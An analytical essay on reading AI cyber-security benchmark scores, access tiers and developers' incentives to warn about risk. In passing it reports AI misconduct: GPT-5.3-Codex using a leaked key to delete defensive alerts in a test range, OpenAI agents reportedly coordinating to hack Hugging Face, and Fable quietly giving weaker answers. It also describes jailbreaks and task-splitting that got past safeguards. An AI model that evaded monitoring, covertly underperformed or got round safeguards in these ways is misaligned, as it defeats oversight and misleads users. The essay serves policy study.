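OpenAI made opposite choices about Anthropic's rule changes on two other tests. It used Claude scores from a modified version of BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, but rejected Anthropic's modifications to OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test. Both choices are in the footnotes, but a reader who looks only at the columns would assume that every model had taken the same test.

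### Checking whether two figures are comparable

Five questions cover most of these problems:

1. Did the models face the same tasks, with none added, removed or repaired?
2. Does each score come from the version named beside it, with comparable safeguards?
3. Did each model have the same number of attempts, and did the testers combine them in the same way?
4. Were the tools, reasoning effort, time and spending limits the same?
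5. Did the testers treat refusals and missing runs in the same way?

If the answer to any of them is "no" or "unknown", part of the difference may come from the test instead of the model. Sonnet 4.5's Cybench result, which appears in both the launch post and the system card, passes because Anthropic used the same 37 challenges and gave results by number of attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex's two CTF results fail on the first and third questions. It is reasonable to compare the 77.6% with the 67.4% in the same row, but not with the result in the system card.

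The problem gets worse when other sources repeat a figure. *Cybersecurity CTFs*, a page on LLM Stats, a site that collects AI test results, ranks GPT-5.3-Codex first of three models with the 77.6% score. The page connects the ranking to a research paper on CTF challenges, but OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention that paper or name any public benchmark as the source of its challenges.

A difference can also be too small to mean much, even when all the settings match. In one AISI test, a model must complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's April system card reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts. A week and a half later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's figure as two out of ten, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI may have tested another version or run the test again. But a model that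 succeeds 20% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so one, two and three successes are all compatible with the same ability. All three results would count as a pass under the rule OpenAI uses for its own Cyber Range.

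## When does a high score mean danger, and when does it mean benefit?

A high score shows only that a model did well on a test. Concluding that the model will help or hurt people takes several more steps, and the evidence can be strong for one step and weak for the next.

### The steps in each argument

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of breaking into web applications. For the score to mean an overall benefit, three more things must be true:

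1. The skill carries over from the test to real security work.
2. People with legitimate aims can get the model to do that work.
3. They gain more from it than attackers do.

For the score to mean danger, four things must be true:

1. The skill carries over to real attacks.
2. People who are willing to attack, and skilled enough to use the model, have access to it.
3. The model gives them uplift over the tools they already have.
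4. The safeguards fail to stop them.

The first step is similar in both lists but often easier for defenders. A company can let an error-prone model probe a copy of its own website all night, and fifty failed attempts would use only computing time. But the company may notice and block an attacker who fails fifty times on the live website.

In the second step towards danger, a person starts the attack, but the model might start it instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was investigating how its tools had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two OpenAI employees said the company's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had set up a message board and shared vulnerabilities there, which helped them break in. Vetting customers can't prevent an attack by the developer's own agents.

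### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI used three tests as early warnings: professional CTF exercises, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High abilities, but could no longer rule them out.

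Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient", as it had been for GPT-5.2-Codex, because each test leaves out something that matters in a real attack. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. The Cyber Range has no defenders to notice and interrupt the model. Its networks also contain less clutter than real ones, so the best route in is easier to spot.

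One Cyber Range scenario did include automatic defences, and it shows how much they matter. GPT-5.3-Codex gained the access it needed but set off too many alerts to finish. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log file by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the hidden string. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed.

Irregular's tests suggest that the skills carried over only partly. The model did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench. It often found a plausible way in, then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular thought the model would help moderately skilled people most and would be less useful in operations that must stay undetected. It said its results measured "assisted reasoning capability, not real-world attack effectiveness".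 Such a model probably helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, although a criminal who goes after thousands of poorly protected targets may not need to stay hidden.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench result is good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not reliably automate whole attacks on well-defended targets. But a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws, and the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex could do that. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software and found it was still making progress after tens of hours, whereas Irregular had stopped each run after 1,000 actions. OpenAI presented the CAISI result as support for giving such models to defenders, but it is equally good evidence that attackers could use the model to find bugs.

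### What "cannot rule out" justifies

If every High model would pass all three tests, a model that fails any of them isn't High, but one that passes them all might not be High either. Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 models like this one are High. All 20 pass the tests, and so do 24 of the 80 weaker models. Only 20 of the 44 models that pass are High, so a model that passes has about a 45% chance of being High.

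Safeguards can be sensible even when a model probably isn't High. If leaving a High model without safeguards does 20 times as much damage as restricting a weaker model unnecessarily, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds about 5%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the reasoning is the same as for fire insurance, which homeowners buy without expecting a fire.

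OpenAI's High classification of GPT-5.3-Codex is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do. It does not prove that the model had elite hacking skill, as a customer might assume, or that it could run a major attack, as a critic might. The same caution applied to GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI concluded that it had reached the Critical level.

Precaution also has drawbacks, mostly for legitimate users. OpenAI tested the model that screens GPT-5.3-Codex's conversations on deliberately difficult examples. The screening model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. The false-alarm rate in ordinary use may be quite different. But if a company applied the "cannot rule out" standard to every model and request, its safeguards would block much of the defensive work that makes the models valuable.

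### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Defenders have several advantages. A software company has its own source code, can search it before release, and can protect all its customers with one fix. If defenders also get the strongest models first, they can remove many flaws before criminals have comparable tools. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gives selected organisations early access for this purpose.

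According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Defenders didn't always need the most powerful model. Companies using Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available.

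Other figures suggest that large software companies can keep fixing flaws at this pace. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July update and credited AI for the surge. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in their highest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It noted that part of the increase may come from people looking harder for bugs.

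The main objection is that finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
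| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. Many reports were also recent, and patches take time. But the backlog is growing. Around the end of August, the dashboard showed 26,153 possible flaws and 421 patches. Over the next ten weeks or so, Claude models found another 11,813 possible flaws, and maintainers made another 208 patches.

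People do most of the slow work, which is reproducing each flaw, judging how serious it is, writing a report, and designing a fix that doesn't break anything else. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. It warned that the period in which AI finds flaws quickly and people patch them slowly "presents new risks".

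A patch can help attackers for a while because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench recreates this situation by giving the model the official fix for each browser flaw. In September's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs. A model with that skill could help someone attack users who haven't installed an update.

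The same card suggests that newer models are improving more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. In one test, Anthropic gave models about 830 starting points in open-source programs and asked them to find and exploit new flaws. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program 17 times and Opus 5 did so four times. Defenders could get most of the benefit from a model that finds flaws well but exploits them poorly, although they do use exploits, for instance to show that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch works. Many attackers need a model that can do both.

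Outside observers disagree about how to judge the programme. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's more detailed public ledger and found only 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, though the dashboard showed 421 at the time. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. If Claude generally overrates severity, defenders have achieved less than the headline numbers suggest, but the unpatched backlog is also less dangerous.

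Attackers don't seem to be exploiting AI-discovered flaws unusually often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. This is reassuring about the flaws that researchers report, but it reveals little about those that attackers find with AI, because attackers have good reason to keep them secret.

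On this evidence, defenders probably gain more where a company owns the code and employs people to fix it. In open-source software maintained by volunteers, far more flaws have been found than fixed, and most of the benefit has yet to arrive. In the long run, developers may catch most of these flaws before release, which would favour defenders much more clearly.

### How access changes the meaning of a score

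A score measures how a model performs under test conditions, but benefit and danger depend on what particular people can get from the model. The clearest example is Anthropic's first paired release, in June 2026, of Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. At launch, only a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos.

When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress on offensive security tasks.

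According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%) in a Firefox test that left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic reported no cyber scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers triggered so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The 98% score is therefore useful to vetted security teams and to anyone worried about stolen models or failed safeguards, but it is almost no guide to what an ordinary Fable customer can do.

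Users need to know when a restriction applies. At launch, Fable also gave deliberately weaker answers to some questions about building advanced AI, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the angry reaction from developers and researchers. Anthropic quickly changed the policy so that Fable would notify the user and either refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model. Until then, a researcher could have chosen Fable for its high scores and received worse help without knowing why.

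OpenAI controls access by checking who its users are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a programme that gives verified defenders more help with security work. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched, any logged-in user could use its advanced security skills, subject to monitoring, but people who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach in April with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

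By May, OpenAI had three levels of access, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the same request could get different answers at each level. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, the standard version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable software. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, also accepted the request to attack a live website. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive and was not meant to be much more capable. A capability test run without safeguards might therefore give all three nearly the same score.

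In August, OpenAI measured how often different versions of GPT-5.6 answered requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login system. Axios reported the results:

| Version | Who can use it | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Vetted defenders doing advanced work | 95% |

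The small difference between the first two rows is surprising, because Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model. The model's own training probably still led it to refuse. The requests were all advanced, so defenders may gain much more from Daybreak Blue in everyday work. But someone with "trusted access" can't necessarily use everything a model scored well on.

Developers can also make a model more beneficial without raising its score. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. If that is right, legitimate users gained more from the change than attackers did.

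Anthropic tries to decide which uses to allow by who gains most from them. Fable 5.1 will search source code for flaws, because people who have the source code usually own it. It won't search compiled programs, the form in which companies ship software to customers, because attackers do that more often. This rule makes sense for commercial software but works less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too, and many of its flaws stay unpatched.

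### When safeguards fail

No developer claims that its safeguards are perfect. For GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, and found six that worked on every example they tried. They attacked only the screening model and used earlier versions of Codex. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts per request. That many attempts might expose an attacker, and OpenAI relied partly on monitoring accounts to catch people who got past the first defences.

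A failed safeguard isn't dangerous if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

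Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. A safeguard had failed, but the failure gave attackers little or no uplift. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though others could test it by running the same requests on the public models the company named. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

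Anthropic then proposed judging a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people can find it. The first criterion directly tests uplift, the step that high scores most often do not establish.

Attackers may also be able to split a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits from it and never succeeded with Fable alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by asking Fable for fixes, explanations or small programs and having a weaker model help turn the material into an attack. This took a lot of manual work, and Anthropic expected weaker models to do about as well unaided. The danger would be greater if the stronger model supplied pieces that the weaker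 model could not have produced.

### Why both readings can be true

Benefit and danger can both increase when a model improves, because they usually affect different people. Suppose a new model helps 1,000 security teams prevent one break-in each, and helps one criminal group carry out 50 extra break-ins. There are 950 fewer break-ins overall, so people are safer on average, but there are also 50 victims who would otherwise have been fine. If one of them is a hospital or a power company, the harm from that attack might cancel out most of the benefit.

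A high score can also mean danger now and benefit later. A company that uses a model to find 500 flaws in its own software this week may be much safer next year, once it has fixed the flaws. Until then, it is in more danger if attackers can use a similar model to find the same ones.

In biology, a high score on one test can indicate benefit and danger at once. Before launching Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers could use this skill to develop treatments, but someone else might use it to design dangerous viruses. Anthropic cited the result when it explained why Fable 5 would not answer most biology and chemistry questions itself.

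## What do developers gain from each presentation?

A high hacking score attracts customers and regulators. Developers often publicise the danger even though it may draw regulators' attention, because a warning can also help to sell a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back because it was so good at hacking. The announcement started an open quarrel about such warnings, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

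### What a high score earns

A high score suggests to customers that a model can save them skilled labour. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, said the newest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

Developers can charge for models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic set Mythos Preview's price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after its partners used up their free credits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that the public version, Claude Fable 5, cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. Fable's buyers were paying for better coding and research, so its price doesn't show how much the hacking skill is worth.

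Investors may take a high score as a sign that a company is ahead. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering listing on the stock market, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Anthropic had most recently reported annualised revenue of $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion, although they count sales through cloud partners differently. A test score is convenient evidence for investors because it is available on launch day, before the revenue comes in.

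A high score can also help with hiring. The launch post appeals to engineers who want to work on the strongest model available, and the system card appeals to those who want to work where people take the dangers seriously.

A high score shows rivals that the skill is achievable and gives them a score to beat. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* listed Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. All three were also launch partners for Mythos Preview, so the two developers were competing for some of the same customers.

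### What a high score costs

Regulators can delay or stop a launch. The US export controls of June 2026 made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to all users for more than two weeks. Later that month, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The government restrictions a developer faces don't depend only on its model's score. While Anthropic was under export controls, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why the government had treated the two companies differently.

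If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can cite the system card to argue that the developer knew what the model could do. The developer's insurer might then charge a higher premium or refuse to cover such attacks.

But a risk report can also help protect the developer from liability. Platformer reported that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability when people used its models to cause serious harm. The protection would apply only if the company had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

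A Platformer columnist cited a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly, and argued that AI executives had helped create this unease through years of warnings. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought the executives had been honest about the risks.

### How a warning can sell

Readers discount a company's praise of its own product because they expect it, but a warning sounds more like a confession. "Our model can break into any browser" and "we are afraid to release our model because it can break into any browser" make the same claim about the model's skill, but many people would find the second more convincing.

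Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who issue such warnings are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He also wrote that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing.

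Both essays are about human extinction, but the argument applies better to hacking, because many businesses want a machine that can find vulnerabilities in their software and few want one that could cause extinction.

A warning about hacking also creates demand for protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. The post also mentioned Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code and suggesting patches, which readers who believed the prediction had a good reason to buy.

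Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fears now look exaggerated, but OpenAI had no paid product to promote at the time.

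### The Mythos Preview dispute

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

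The company based its case on what the model had already done. In a few weeks, it had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

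Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers. It wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It wanted defenders to repair the most important software first, and hoped eventually to offer models of this class to everyone, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

The system card, published the same day, was unusually the less alarming of the two documents, even though the other was addressed to customers and the press. In the card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", although it saw signs that keeping them low could become difficult. The difference in tone makes sense because this formal conclusion covered weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The company noted that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model.

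Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, also criticized Anthropic in a memo to staff, which Platformer reported on in the week after the announcement. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

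Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" may be right about Mythos Preview, but it is awkward given his own record. In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was also selling a rival product, and the charge is useful marketing for a company whose selling point is wider access.

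### Was the warning true?

A developer that warns about its model's dangerous capabilities may gain from the warning, just as a roofer may earn money by telling a homeowner that her roof is about to leak. That is a good reason to have someone else test the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did roughly that for Mythos Preview. AISI tested both companies' models but doesn't sell them. It published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, then tested a newer version of the model for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Last Ones is AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a second simulated network, which includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

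| AISI test | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level CTF tasks | 73% | Not reported | 66.7% |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The 66.7% comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, and AISI may have used a slightly different set of tasks for each model. The two CTF scores have margins of error of more than ten points, so they are too close to rank the models.

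The newer version of Mythos Preview looks better than GPT-5.5, but ten attempts each is a small sample. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, Mythos Preview would still lead by three or more about 18% of the time. Mythos Preview also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its lead.

Epoch AI found a clearer difference when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (probably between 3 and 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (probably between 1 and 5). According to Epoch AI, some people had seen no gap between the two models because several early comparisons used the older version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests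 on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. The surge in reported flaws after its release may partly reflect higher spending on the search, including Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Anthropic had led its announcement with the thousands of flaws the model had found, the part of its claim with the least support.

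AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected company networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's forecast of severe consequences.

### Who could use each model?

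The difference in access is Altman's best evidence. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out in May that anyone could use GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview. Sceptics added that no cyber catastrophe had followed. If the public could safely have GPT-5.5, it is fair to ask why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from nearly everyone.

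But the public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write working exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted defenders could use, was roughly on par with Mythos, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). So by May, within weeks of Altman's complaint, both companies were restricting access to the skill that had caused the argument.

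OpenAI and Anthropic handled their models' harmless uses differently. OpenAI let ordinary customers use GPT-5.5 for coding and office work while safeguards blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for all purposes, and its customers waited until 9 June for Fable 5. Anthropic could probably have allowed harmless uses earlier if it had built the safeguards earlier. That is a reasonable criticism of its preparations, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger.

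The timing of Fable 5's release raised another doubt. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for the general release of Mythos-level hacking skills. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release was consistent with that statement because Fable 5's users don't get those skills, but a customer who saw only the headlines might have concluded that Anthropic considered the danger over once it had a product to sell.

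On this evidence, Anthropic's warning was largely true about exploits but less well supported about finding flaws. The warning was probably also good for business. Altman may well have been right about the marketing, but that doesn't change what the model could do.

### Two audiences for one claim

When a company profits from a claim whether or not it is true, outsiders learn little from hearing it. The economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, modeled how a second audience changes this. Cheap talk is a claim that is free to make, non-binding, and unverifiable. The speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each audience chooses between two actions based on what it believes. A claim is credible only if the speaker would not gain by lying in either situation.

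In a hypothetical example, a developer has either a strong model or a weak one, and only the developer knows which. It can claim that the model's hacking ability is "high" or "low", and claiming "low" neither benefits nor harms the developer.

| Result of claiming "high" | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| From customers | +6 | +3 |
| From regulators | −4 | −4 |
| Total, if both are listening | +2 | −1 |

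If customers and regulators hear the same statement, a developer with a strong model gains 2 by claiming "high", while one with a weak model would lose 1 by making the same claim. Only the strong developer makes the claim, so both audiences can believe it.

In private, the developer can tell each audience something different. Every developer tells customers "high", because even one with a weak model gains 3 that way. Every developer also tells regulators "low" to avoid a loss of 4, so neither audience learns anything. When the speaker addresses both audiences publicly, each one keeps the speaker honest with the other, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. Their example is a company that wants to look rich to the agencies that rate its bonds and poor to its trade union.

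Developers make honest public claims only while the cost from regulators is between 3 and 6. If the cost were 2, a weak developer would gain 1 by exaggerating, and every developer would claim "high". If it were 7, even a strong developer would lose by telling the truth, and every developer would claim "low". Regulation that is too light or too heavy can therefore make public claims uninformative.

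Developers may also prefer to be vague. Suppose that customers buy the model and regulators leave it alone unless they hear something definite. A strong developer then earns 6 by keeping quiet instead of 2 by making an honest public claim, and a weak one earns 3 instead of 0. Farrell and Gibbons describe such a speaker as choosing to "remain inscrutable".

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind in a laboratory. Speakers shared more information in games where the theory allows honest communication, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

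### How well does the model fit?

Launch posts and system cards are both public, so in principle a developer is speaking to everyone in each, but most people don't read both. If customers read only the launch post and officials read only the system card, the developer can communicate with each group almost privately.

OpenAI's two accounts of GPT-5.3-Codex's CTF results differ in a way that slightly suggests OpenAI tailored its message, but different test conditions may explain the gap.

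Anthropic did the opposite with Mythos Preview and reported "high" to everyone. In the example, only a developer with a strong model would do that, and AISI's tests later showed that the model was strong. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra also doesn't fit the private pattern, because a developer that told regulators whatever suited it would be unlikely to choose its own most alarming label.

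The model leaves out several things that matter here, most importantly that outsiders can check a capability claim. AISI and Irregular test models before or soon after release, and customers find out within days whether a product works. These checks make exaggeration riskier than it is in the example.

A second problem is that a safety rating has direct consequences, whatever anyone believes about it. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a similar case from the 1970s, when inflation was high and American companies could lower their taxes by switching to an accounting method that reported smaller profits. Many didn't switch, perhaps because they wanted to impress the stock market. Farrell and Gibbons point out that this isn't cheap talk, because the tax bill depends on the reported figure. A High rating at OpenAI isn't cheap talk either, since the company's own framework then requires safeguards.

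The example also assumes that the warning brings developers no benefit. Suppose instead that it impresses customers and adds 2 to what each developer earns from them. A weak developer would then gain 5 from customers and lose 4 with regulators, coming out 1 ahead by exaggerating. Both kinds of developer would claim "high", so nobody could learn anything from the claim. If fear-based marketing works, it therefore offsets the penalty that made public claims believable.

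Finally, developers release new models every few months, so a company that exaggerated in April would have trouble getting anyone to believe it in September. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of their analysis. They also assume that each audience acts separately, whereas regulators can take a developer's customers away altogether, as the June export controls did.

### Do the developers believe their own warnings?

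A developer's sincerity doesn't determine whether its warning is true, but it still matters because outsiders can't test everything and have to decide how far to trust the developer's judgement.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, offered three arguments against the cynical view:

- **Independent experts agree.** He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster at 10% or higher.
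- **The warnings came first.** Company leaders said the same things before they had companies to promote.
- **It would be a foolish plot.** He thinks that frightening people about your own product is a terrible way to make money.

The survey provides evidence about the danger but little evidence about anyone's motives. The second argument, which Altman's 2015 essay illustrates well, is better evidence of sincerity, but someone who sincerely fears superhuman AI can still exaggerate what this year's model can do. The third is the weakest, because a warning can be risky for a company and still benefit it, as when Mythos Preview brought Anthropic some of the world's largest technology companies as partners.

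Expensive actions usually show whether a company believes its own warning better than statements do. A useful test is whether a company that didn't believe the warning would have accepted the same cost. Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the general public by withholding Mythos Preview, while it was competing closely with OpenAI for business customers. It also offered $100 million in free usage, and its own rules didn't require either step.

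Sceptics can reply that Anthropic gave up less than it seems. Free credits cost a developer less than their face value, and these went to the kind of organisation that might later become a large customer. Dresser also wrote in her memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. If that was true, the company might have struggled to serve the general public anyway. She was hardly a neutral witness, but her point is fair. Withholding the model is moderate evidence that Anthropic meant what it said.

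OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence because the government had asked for the restrictions. The company said it didn't want such controls to become normal.

Anthropic made a larger gesture on 30 November 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

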